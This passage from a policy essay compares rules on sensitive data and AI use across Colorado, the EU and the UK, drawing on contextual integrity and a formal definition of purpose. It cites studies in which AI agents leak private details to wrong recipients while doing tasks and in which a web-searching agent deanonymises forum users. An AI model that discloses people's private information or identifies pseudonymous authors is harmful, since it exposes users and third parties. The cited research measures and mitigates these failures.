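Colorado took a broader approach in its 2024 AI Act but has since replaced it. The Act was the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI systems, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It would have required companies to take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado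 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must issue detailed rules by the same date.

The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. This test looks easier to meet than the federal one, since the benefits officer's model could influence the refusal without being its principal basis. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists the covered areas as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The technology must also process personal data, according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, but the data need not be sensitive.

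Companies have to work out for themselves whether the law covers their systems. A deployer covered by the law must tell people before using the technology, keep records for three years and explain its decisions in plain language, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. People can ask for corrections to their data and for a human to review the decision. These duties apply around each decision, whereas the 2024 Act would have made companies manage the system's risks all year round. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation and says only the attorney general can enforce the law. An applicant who is refused a loan therefore cannot sue under it, which is the lack of compensation that Kaminski criticises.

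Under the EU, US federal and Colorado rules, the organisation that classifies an AI system would have less work to do if it decided the system was not covered. A rule based on a list of data types gives organisations less room to classify in their own favour, because a hospital would find it hard to deny that a pathology report is health data.

### The four cases again

Supporters of purpose-based limits claim that such limits restrict harmful uses of ordinary data and leave harmless uses of sensitive data alone. In The Hill's *A smarter way to prevent the misuse of personal data*, the data scientist Ellie Graeden says that rules about data do the opposite, regulating both too much and too little. Graeden would prefer an approach like the EU's for flour, which must meet rules on genetically modified ingredients when it is used in bread but not in Play-Doh.

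The table applies the three sets of rules to the four cases from the start. For the federal memorandum, it assumes that a government agency runs the clinic or makes the loan.

| | EU AI Act | US federal memorandum | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transcribing a clinic letter** | Not high-risk | Not high-impact | Not covered |
| **Deciding a patient's treatment** | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-impact | Probably covered, since health care is on the list |
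| **Recommending recipes from grocery purchases** | Not high-risk | Not high-impact | Not covered |
| **Refusing a loan on the strength of grocery purchases** | High-risk | High-impact | Covered |

These cases support the claim. All three sets of rules cover the grocery-based loan refusal, which a list of sensitive data would miss, and none of them burdens the transcription.

The transcription is riskier than it appears in the table. The letter can leak, and none of the three sets of rules gives it extra protection for containing health data. A hospital in the EU would still have to follow the GDPR, but that protection is based on the type of data, not the use. The program can also make mistakes. If it leaves out an allergy and another doctor prescribes from the letter, a low-stakes task has contributed to a consequential decision, which nobody could have predicted from the task alone.

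Lists of uses also have gaps. A supermarket could use the same grocery records to charge each customer the most that person is likely to pay. The data are ordinary, but the pricing might hurt poorer families with few other shops nearby more than being refused a credit card would. Retail pricing is neither in Annex III nor among Colorado's listed areas, so Solove's complaint that lists are arbitrary applies to lists of uses as well. A regulator applying Solove's own standard could act against the supermarket, but would first have to show how much harm the prices do.

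## The case for restricting combinations of data and use

Legislators could deal with gaps such as personalised pricing by adding entries to their lists. Or they could judge data and use together, asking whether a particular use suits particular data, given who collected it and on what understanding. Some laws already do this. For example, US law lets credit bureaus release a person's credit report only for listed purposes.

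### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the best-known theory of this kind, contextual integrity, in 2004. Each area of social life, such as medicine, education or shopping, has its own norms about who may pass what information to whom. A flow of information respects privacy if it follows these norms and violates privacy if it breaks them, however intimate or dull the information is. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* quotes Nissenbaum's definition of privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", rather than a right to secrecy or control.

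Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Suppose a hospital consultant sends a clinic letter to the patient's family doctor. Each row of the table changes only one parameter of this flow.

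| Parameter | Proper flow | Change that makes it improper |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | The consultant | A porter who found the letter on a printer |
| **Recipient** | The family doctor | The patient's employer |
| **Subject** | The patient | The patient's sister, who sees a different family doctor |
| **Type of information** | The diagnosis and prescription | The patient's gambling debts, which have no bearing on the illness |
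| **Transmission principle** | In confidence, for the patient's treatment | On the understanding that the family doctor may sell the letter to advertisers |

A list of sensitive data treats the porter's letter and the consultant's letter alike, since both contain the same health data. It would also rank the diagnosis above the debts, although here the consultant should leave out the debts. The purpose of the flow appears mainly in the transmission principle, so a rule about purpose alone would cover only part of the table.

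The theory also explains what is wrong with refusing someone a loan because of their grocery purchases. Shoppers let the supermarket record their purchases to buy food and perhaps collect loyalty points, and a lender is a new recipient that gets the data under a new condition. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one conglomerate owned both the supermarket and the lender, but shopping and credit are still different contexts with different norms.

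Personalised pricing is a harder case for contextual integrity, because the records never leave the supermarket. The theory is about how information should move, so it offers less help in deciding whether a price is fair. A defender could still say that the supermarket has broken the condition on which it got the data.

### Testing AI agents on contextual norms

An AI agent with access to someone's email, calendar and documents has to make many judgments of this kind. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, specifying for each which items the agent's message had to include and which it had to leave out. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the remaining tasks on a to-do list, and it sent all twelve, including errands involving the vet and the plumber.

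On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so these figures are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they leak in ordinary use. The scenarios also reflected the researchers' own view of what is appropriate, and they accept that this may vary between cultures and organisations.

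Goel and Gurevych then told three of the agents to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing anything. The leakage rate on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of all tasks in which the agents included everything required rose from 63% to 86%. They also tried a separate filter model, which was not given the task, to remove private-looking items from each draft. It reduced leaks too, but the share of complete messages fell from 63% to 23%. The filter had much the same weakness as a data-based limit, since it had access to the information but not to the reason for sending it.

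Newer models still disclose information they shouldn't. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail and Slack. Privacy laws determined which disclosures were forbidden, but the agents did not see those rules. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked on the fewest tasks (32.5%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on the most (94.4%). This was another stress test, because it included only tasks on which a different agent had already leaked.

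On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they should have withheld and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of the social security numbers and 17.1% of the credit card details. They also broke the GDPR's general provisions more often than Article 9, its rule on special categories of data. The agents seem to have learned something like a list of sensitive data, and to be much worse at judging what is appropriate to share with a particular recipient.

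Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, tested whether a genuine purpose could lead a model to share information with the wrong recipient. In one scenario, a course provider's billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them. The four models, all fairly old, always shared information with the right recipient, but each sometimes also shared it with the wrong one when the purpose was genuine. A check on purpose alone would have the same weakness.

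### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The GDPR links data to use through purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. Unlike a restriction based only on use, this rule depends on where the data came from. A lender might lawfully run a credit model on data it collected for lending but not on data a supermarket collected for deliveries.

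Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible:

- any link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they belong to a special category
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

Grocery purchases are not especially sensitive, which favours reusing them, but credit scoring has little connection with selling food, and being refused credit is a serious consequence. The GDPR's compatibility test therefore depends on both the type of data and the effect of the use. An organisation can skip the test if the person consents or certain laws authorise the new use, and scientific research is presumed to be compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards.

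Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call purpose limitation "rather toothless" in practice. The organisation that wants to reuse the data applies the test itself, and they consider its criteria insubstantial.

The principle is even harder to apply to training a general-purpose model. A developer cannot specify in advance what people will use the model for, and giving the purpose as "training AI" leaves that question open. Much of the data also predates any plan for the model. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz observe that companies rarely collect customer data to train models but often want to reuse it for training. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who train open-ended models on brain recordings collected decades ago for clinical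 studies.

Some people have concluded that Europe should give up purpose limitation. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) quotes several of them, including the politician Axel Voss, who co-wrote that innovation depends on "allowing data to be processed without a pre-determined purpose". Biega and Finck disagree, partly because adding data often brings diminishing improvements. But they studied profiling and recommendation systems, which have fairly definite purposes. They also acknowledge that removing someone's data from a trained model is expensive, so a regulator who finds a breach after training may have no cheap remedy.

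Recent UK reforms give organisations significantly more freedom to reuse personal data for AI training, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

### Attaching the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, think the main gap in regulation arises after a model is trained. They imagine a university hospital that records psychiatric patients, with their consent, and trains a model to detect depression from a voice. If the hospital anonymises the recordings and trains the model carefully, neither the recordings nor the model contains personal data, and the GDPR no longer restricts what happens to them. An insurer could buy the model and run it on people who phone for a quote. The GDPR would apply to those callers' data, but a caller who refuses consent may not get insurance. The scenario is plausible, since heise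 online's *AI models* mentions a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voices.

Under their proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset would also have to trace and prove the dataset's original purpose, even if the data are now anonymous. Developers would assess how others might misuse a model and, if any likely use were high-risk, enter the model in a public register. Before releasing such a model for anyone to download, they would need a decision from a supervisory authority. The authority could instead require them to keep the model on their own servers and give access only to approved users.

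The proposal suits the depression model because one institution collected the data for one purpose. A language model learns from text that millions of people wrote for many different purposes, so a strict reading of the proposal might forbid such models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes use a looser standard, which requires only that the new purpose be compatible with the old one, but this is the kind of test they criticise in the GDPR.

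The proposal could also block useful work. As an example of beneficial reuse, Biega and Finck describe training a program on recordings from voice-operated devices to predict the speaker's health. This is close to what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier fear. Whether such a program helps or harms depends on who runs it and what they do with the result. For this reason, Engler (2022) argued in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that the EU should concentrate on how people deploy high-risk models. The AI Act already covers software that screens job applicants.

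Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that rules on deployment come too late. In their view, anyone who holds the depression model has power over everyone whose voice they can record, even before using it on anyone. This argument is persuasive for a model with one dangerous ability and a known owner, but less so for a general-purpose model, because the authority would have to foresee uses that the developer could not.

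### Automated decisions in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR combines limits on data and limits on use more directly. It generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and paragraph 4 sets a stricter rule for decisions based on special-category data. The EU's highest court widened the article's reach in the SCHUFA judgment, which concerned credit scores.

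The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The table compares the rules for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
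|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary personal data** | Forbidden unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Allowed, with safeguards |
| **Special-category data** | Forbidden unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for substantial public interest | Forbidden unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision serves substantial public interest and a contract or law requires it |

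Suppose a British lender wants a program to refuse card applicants because of their grocery purchases, with no human involved. Under the old rule, the lender would have struggled to show that this was necessary for the contract, and would probably have needed each applicant's explicit consent. It can now rely on an ordinary legal ground, such as its legitimate interests. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. If the program also uses applicants' medical records, however, the stricter rule still applies, because it covers decisions based even "partly" on special-category data.

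Supporters of the change say the old rule hindered useful automation. Shoosmiths' *UK data reform bold but balanced* notes that the rule conflicted with the government's plans to automate public services. Solicitors Journal's *Exploring the Data (Use and Access) Act* reports the government's claim that the Act will simplify the rules and encourage innovation while keeping standards high. It also says the Information Commissioner broadly supported the Act.

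The argument against the change is that it shifts work from the lender to the applicant. The lender no longer needs a special justification before automating the refusal, so the applicant has to notice a bad decision and challenge it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, writing about EU law, explain that such individual rights tend to protect people poorly because violations are hard to prove, each one usually does little damage and few reach a court. The Act also relaxes the rule for consequential decisions based on ordinary data, which lists of sensitive data miss. Still, the old rule may have protected the applicant less than it appeared, since a lender could make consent a condition of applying.

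### The cost of classifying twice

Under either law, an organisation has to decide whether a decision is significant and whether it uses sensitive data. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to identify all their significant automated decisions, confirm the legal basis for any that use special-category data, and document how humans review them. A bank with one credit-scoring program can do most of this once. With a general-purpose model, the significance of the decision and the sensitivity of the data may change from one prompt to the next. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends deploying models for specific applications, where the context is fixed.

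Software can do some of the checking. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) compares ways of controlling access to documents. The common method, granting access by job role, cannot express a transmission principle, but a system that also checks other attributes can do so without leaving the decision to a language model. Someone still has to supply the correct attributes, including the purpose.

Classifying both data and use also creates two chances of error, and their effect depends on whether a rule requires both conditions or either one. Suppose a company correctly recognises 90% of consequential decisions and 90% of sensitive data, and its mistakes are independent. A strict rule that applies only when both are present, as in the UK, would cover 81% of the cases it should. A rule that applied when either was present would miss only 1% of those cases, but it would also burden the clinic-letter transcription.

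Both laws also require a judgment about whether a human was meaningfully involved. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, says human review must be "more than a token gesture". A clerk who approves every refusal within seconds would not meet that standard, but the refusals would be recorded as human decisions. A regulator might have to watch the clerk at work to prove that the review was not meaningful.

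## Whether sensitivity can be read off the data

The UK's stricter rule for automated decisions applies when a program relies even partly on special-category data, so a lender that scores applicants by their grocery purchases has to know whether receipts count. Receipts do not mention anyone's health or religion, but two years of them may show gluten-free bread every week, or plenty of meat and never any pork. Someone could infer a health condition from the first pattern or a religion from the second, so the lender cannot tell from the column headings in its database whether the data is special-category.

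In a post that PogoWasRight quotes, Solove argues that with modern analytics "all personal data is likely sensitive data". If so, a list of sensitive data would have to cover all personal data and would be no use to legislators. A more modest claim is that such lists miss some data that reveal protected facts but still pick out the most revealing kinds. Legislators can fill those gaps by adding to the list.

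### How ordinary data reveal protected facts

The simplest way to infer a sensitive trait from ordinary data is to use a proxy. Regular orders of halal meat suggest that a customer is Muslim, although people of any religion may shop at a good halal butcher near their home.

Facts that reveal little separately can also reveal a lot together, which is called aggregation. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite two well-known results. Postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans, and four records of where a person was and when single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset.

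Statistical inference relies on what other people have disclosed. A model learns which purchases correlate with a religion from customers who have stated theirs, then applies the pattern to customers who have not. Customers who keep their religion private have little protection if enough similar people disclose theirs.

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted sensitive traits from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for Black and white Americans and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model would classify a single person, because choosing between two people is easier.

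Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of labelled profiles to train their model, but ten years later Staab, Vero and colleagues needed only a prompt (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023). They read the comments of 520 Reddit users and labelled attributes such as age, income and location, which took about 112 hours. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, matched their labels on its first guess 85.5% of the time, doing best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In one illustration, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that the city is Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

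Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Accuracy roughly halved for the attributes that were easiest to spot, often because the user had stated them outright. For the hardest ones it fell only from 69% to 62%, though there were few of these. The tool works much like a list of sensitive data and, as one would expect, it misses clues that fall outside its categories.

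The study is limited evidence about lists of sensitive data. Its labels are the researchers' own guesses, and they scored the models only on those they felt fairly sure of. They also chose forums where people were likely to give away personal details. None of the eight attributes they tested is a special category under the GDPR, although place of birth can be a proxy for ethnicity.

### What newer models can infer

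Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from what they had written. They summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and links, and let the agent search the web. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The users had all linked their LinkedIn profiles to their accounts, so they were not hiding their identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. They also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. It named 9 of the scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

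Identifying someone can expose a protected fact about them, just as inferring the fact can. A pseudonymous post about depression becomes health data about a known person once someone identifies its author.

Photographs can be just as revealing. *Position* (2025) describes a craze that April for uploading pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified where they were taken.

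The most direct test of protected facts is *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which measured what AI assistants give away by accident. Each assistant had a file of everyday notes about an invented user, plus three records pointing to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, Judaism or financial distress. It then answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A separate model saw only the message and the reply, and had three guesses at the trait. Huang and colleagues repeated each task without the sensitive records and subtracted the guesses that were still right.

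| Model | Trait named, ordinary prompt | Trait guessed, ordinary prompt | Trait named, privacy prompt | Trait guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

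When the prompt told the assistants to protect the user's privacy, three of them almost never named the trait, but the other model could still guess it in 16% to 25% of cases. The clues were requests such as low-sodium food (high blood pressure), pasteurised food (pregnancy) or a mini-fridge for medication (diabetes). A filter that searches for the names of health conditions would let all of these through. Huang and colleagues counted leaks only on tasks that the assistants could have done without them. For example, an assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine.

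The risk from a single message is lower than the percentages, because a case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the trait. The users were also fictional, and the researchers picked traits that affect what people eat, buy or book. But an assistant writes many messages on a person's behalf, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites evidence that such leaks accumulate over repeated interactions.

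### How the EU's top court widened the list

The Court of Justice of the EU has also recognised that ordinary data can reveal protected facts, but it has extended the list that Solove would abandon.

*Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (Case C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. The Court observed that a partner's name, though not inherently sensitive, can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and it held that data which indirectly reveal a protected fact fall under Article 9. It also found that publishing several such details together makes the intrusion worse, because readers can combine them. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis concluded in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that deleting the sensitive columns from a database may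 not be enough if an AI model can still use proxies for them.

Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, arose from a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. The Court held that visiting a website, such as a gay dating site or a political party's page, can by itself reveal special-category data, and it left national courts to decide which visits do. According to Truth on the Market (2023), the Court's adviser, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, had suggested distinguishing data that are sensitive on their face from data that become sensitive only when aggregated, but the Court did not expressly adopt this narrower approach.

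The broadest ruling concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, including some that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a customer's name, address and order are health data because they could reveal an illness by "comparison or deduction". The customer might be buying for somebody else, but the Court required only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer. The pharmacist therefore needs the customer's explicit consent to process this data. The law firm Härting calls the Court's approach "extremely broad".

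The Court did not say how high the probability must be. Its ruling is about medicines, but someone who orders gluten-free bread every week is also more likely to have coeliac disease. If that were enough, an EU supermarket would need explicit consent, or another of Article 9's exceptions, to keep its sales records by customer. If nearly all data allow some inference of this kind, the strict rules for special categories would apply to nearly all of it. Regulators would then have to treat much of everyday commerce as unlawful or choose which breaches to pursue.

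They seem likely to choose the obvious ones. In October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, €8.5 million. Arntz (2026) explains in *Grindr users' sensitive data shared through ad auctions without valid consent* that the data could reveal the sexual orientation of people who used Grindr, a gay dating app. That inference doesn't require a language model. Even so, the fine came about six years after the campaign group noyb complained in 2020, according to noyb's *Privacy win*.

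### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission considered reversing the Court's approach. A draft of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in November 2025 would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveal a protected fact. The final proposal did not change the definition, as Brandstätter reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025).

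The Commission instead proposed the narrower definition of personal data that CED criticised. This could have had a similar effect, because Article 9 protects only personal data. But the results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that the change might have exempted fewer files than companies hoped. If an agent can identify many people from free text for a few dollars each, a company that receives detailed letters without names may well have reasonable means of identifying the patients, so the letters would still count as personal data.

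The EU's member states rejected the new definition and kept the existing one in their negotiating position of October 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position also clarifies the rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the definitions of personal and sensitive data remain unchanged.

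The Court's broad reading helps explain why AI companies want an exception for training. If a passing mention of someone's husband can be special-category data, almost any large collection of web pages contains some. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the exception for sensitive data that turn up incidentally.

### Compilations of unclassified facts

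Military secrecy has long had the same problem. A canteen's food orders, a bus timetable and a list of cancelled leave may each be harmless, but together they could show that a unit is about to deploy. Under Executive Order 13526, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and that connection meets the usual standard of harm.

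Under the American approach, the label applies to the compilation, and the individual food orders stay unclassified. The Court of Justice instead applied the label to single items, such as the partner's name or the medicine order, because of what someone might deduce from them. The American approach burdens ordinary data much less, because a supermarket could handle individual receipts freely and apply stricter rules only to a long purchase history linked to a name.

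But the American approach relies on an official noticing a compilation. A model that searches thousands of unclassified files can create a new compilation with each answer, before any official has reviewed it. A cloud service authorised only for unclassified data could therefore produce a classified fact from inputs that were all correctly labelled. Classifying a compilation also does not stop a foreign analyst from assembling the same facts from public sources.

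### Replies from defenders of lists

Defenders of lists can point out that inferences are often wrong, especially about rare traits. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers have some illness, and a model flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 customers, it flags 90 who have the illness and 990 who don't, so about 92% of the people it flags don't have it. This is a good reason to doubt that receipts are equivalent to medical records.

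That is less reassuring for the 990 if a lender acts on the result. A model can also improve its accuracy by answering only when its confidence is high. In one test, Lermen and colleagues used this approach to link 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, and 99% of the matches they made were correct. An older method linked 0.1%. But at the same 99% accuracy, they matched only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film forums. How much an inference reveals depends heavily on the data and on what the person making it can compare them with.

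Another reply is that a short list with thresholds still prevents the worst cases. Anyone who reads a pathology report learns the diagnosis, but inferring one from a receipt takes other data and a reason to look. The US rule on bulk data adds minimum quantities, such as health data on 10,000 people. This threshold is arbitrary, since a leak would be just as bad for each of 9,999 people, but companies can tell whether they meet it. *InferPriv* partly supports this reply. Telling the assistants to protect sensitive information nearly eliminated the most blatant disclosures in three models and reduced the subtler ones in all five, and the assistants completed almost as many tasks as before.

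A legislature could also regulate the act of inferring. The EU AI Act already does this in part by forbidding employers to use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The ban does not cover emotions inferred from the wording of an email, so it still depends partly on the type of data. A broader rule, covering any input, would answer Hoofnagle's complaint that use-only regulation ignores analysis. But inferring a trait is a task, so this would be a purpose-based limit, and enforcers would have to find out what the model was doing. That may be difficult when nobody asked for the inference. In *InferPriv*, the assistants were told to book hotels, and the recipient made the guess about diabetes.

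### Leaky lists and sensitive data

There is strong evidence, across several kinds of data and several generations of models, that lists of sensitive data types miss other data that can reveal sensitive information. The problem persists after someone removes the obvious identifiers or instructs the model to protect privacy. If a company deletes its health column and treats the remaining data as ordinary, that data can probably still reveal sensitive information about some of its customers.

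The claim that all data are sensitive goes well beyond this evidence. To support it, researchers would need to sample ordinary records at random and measure how often they reveal a protected fact. Staab and colleagues instead chose forums with talkative users, Lermen and colleagues chose users who had published their names, and Huang and colleagues planted the secrets themselves. The models often failed even under these favourable conditions. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for testing this kind of inference, and *Position* reports that only 5.8% of published privacy work studies it.

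Solove is more convincing when he says that the type of data alone cannot determine how sensitive they are. One receipt for gluten-free bread reveals little about anyone, but two years of receipts may reveal a great deal to an insurer that can compare them with medical claims. A list of sensitive data types can correctly include pathology reports, but leaving receipts off it doesn't show that they need no protection.

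## Whether a purpose can be defined and recognised

A purpose-based limit on credit decisions would cover the use of grocery receipts whether or not they count as sensitive data. But a lender could say that it scores shoppers only to decide who gets discount vouchers, and the program and the receipts would look the same either way. To apply the limit, a regulator needs a definition of purpose precise enough to settle which actions serve it, and a way to tell when a stated purpose is false.

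### A formal definition

Privacy laws often restrict data to certain purposes without explaining what makes an action count as being for a purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposed the first formal definition. An action is for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible. The plan doesn't have to succeed. If a doctor orders a test to reach a diagnosis, the test is for diagnosis even if it finds nothing.

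They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices whose results are uncertain. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. It also gives each action in each state a reward, a number that measures how much the action serves the purpose. Treatment and profit would therefore assign different rewards to the same states and actions. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². The best plan has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

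An optimal plan can still contain pointless but harmless steps, so Tschantz and colleagues exclude any action that the planner could drop without making the plan worse. This test is weaker than necessity. If a doctor must consult one of two equally good specialists, neither consultation is necessary, because the other would do, but whichever one the doctor chooses is still for diagnosis.

### The doctor's referral

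In the main example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. Doctors may send records out only for treatment, and an auditor wants to know whether a referral to the doctor's own practice followed that rule. An X-ray has a 90% chance of being clear enough to diagnose from. If it isn't, the practice's analysis has an 80% chance of making a diagnosis possible. A diagnosis scores 12 on the treatment scale, and each referral scores 9 on the profit scale.

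The table gives the value of each choice once the doctor has seen the X-ray. The discount factor of 0.9 is illustrative, since the original example doesn't specify one.

| X-ray | Doctor's choice | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | 12 | 0 |
| Clear | Refer, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 9 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | Refer, then diagnose if the test works | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 9 |

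A referral after a clear X-ray only delays the diagnosis, so it can't be part of the best plan for treatment. If the hospital's log shows such a referral, the auditor has proved a violation. When the X-ray is unclear, a referral is the best choice for both treatment and profit, so the auditor can't tell from the log which purpose the doctor had in mind.

Tschantz and colleagues go further and say that the doctor's whole plan could be optimal for either purpose. By their own numbers this isn't quite right, because a doctor who cared only about profit would refer the clear X-rays too. An auditor can therefore learn more about the doctor's purpose from a hundred patients than from one, although a doctor who refers only unclear X-rays may still want the money.

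Their audit algorithm automates the comparison:

1. Check whether any logged action was worth no more than stopping. If so, report a violation.
2. Calculate the value of the best possible plan.
3. Calculate it again with a huge penalty on every alternative to the logged actions, so that the plan has to include them.
4. If the second value is lower, report a violation. If the two are equal, the result is inconclusive.

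Before the X-ray, the best treatment plan is worth about 10.5. Requiring the plan to refer a clear X-ray lowers this to about 9.5, while requiring it to refer an unclear one makes no difference.

The wording of a rule affects what an audit can prove. If records may be used only for treatment, an auditor can sometimes prove a violation, but Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance, because the logged actions will usually fit some other purpose as well. If records may not be used for profit, an auditor cannot prove a violation but can sometimes prove compliance, by showing that none of the best plans for making a profit would have produced the log.

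The definition also assumes that people plan perfectly. A cautious doctor who refers a clear X-ray for a second look would fail the audit, even if the doctor's only purpose was to help the patient. Actions with several purposes are harder still. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a traveller from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture at a conference in Washington. The traveller could drive to either one, but must fly to attend both. The traveller would not have flown if either event had been missing, so each flight seems to be for both. The conference would then have some reason to pay for the flight to New York, which seems wrong. Tschantz and colleagues leave this problem open.

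Even a perfect test of purpose would not show that an action was acceptable. If a lender tells an AI agent to reduce defaults, and pharmacy records help to predict them, an agent that fetches those records does so for the permitted purpose. The lender would need a further rule about means, most obviously a limit on health data.

Because the doctor can deny a profit motive, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a hospital may do better to forbid referrals to a doctor's own practice, or to require a second opinion first. A ban would deprive some patients of a useful test, but an auditor could enforce it from the log without guessing at anyone's motives.

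### Databases that ask for a purpose

Some databases already restrict data by purpose. Under purpose-based access control, each item is labelled with its permitted purposes, and each request has a purpose that the user declares or the system takes from the user's job. A patient might let a hospital use their home address for billing but not for fundraising. A staff member who gives fundraising as the purpose of a search would then see a blank address. Programmers can also label both data and code by purpose, so that a program won't compile if it passes billing data to the fundraising module.

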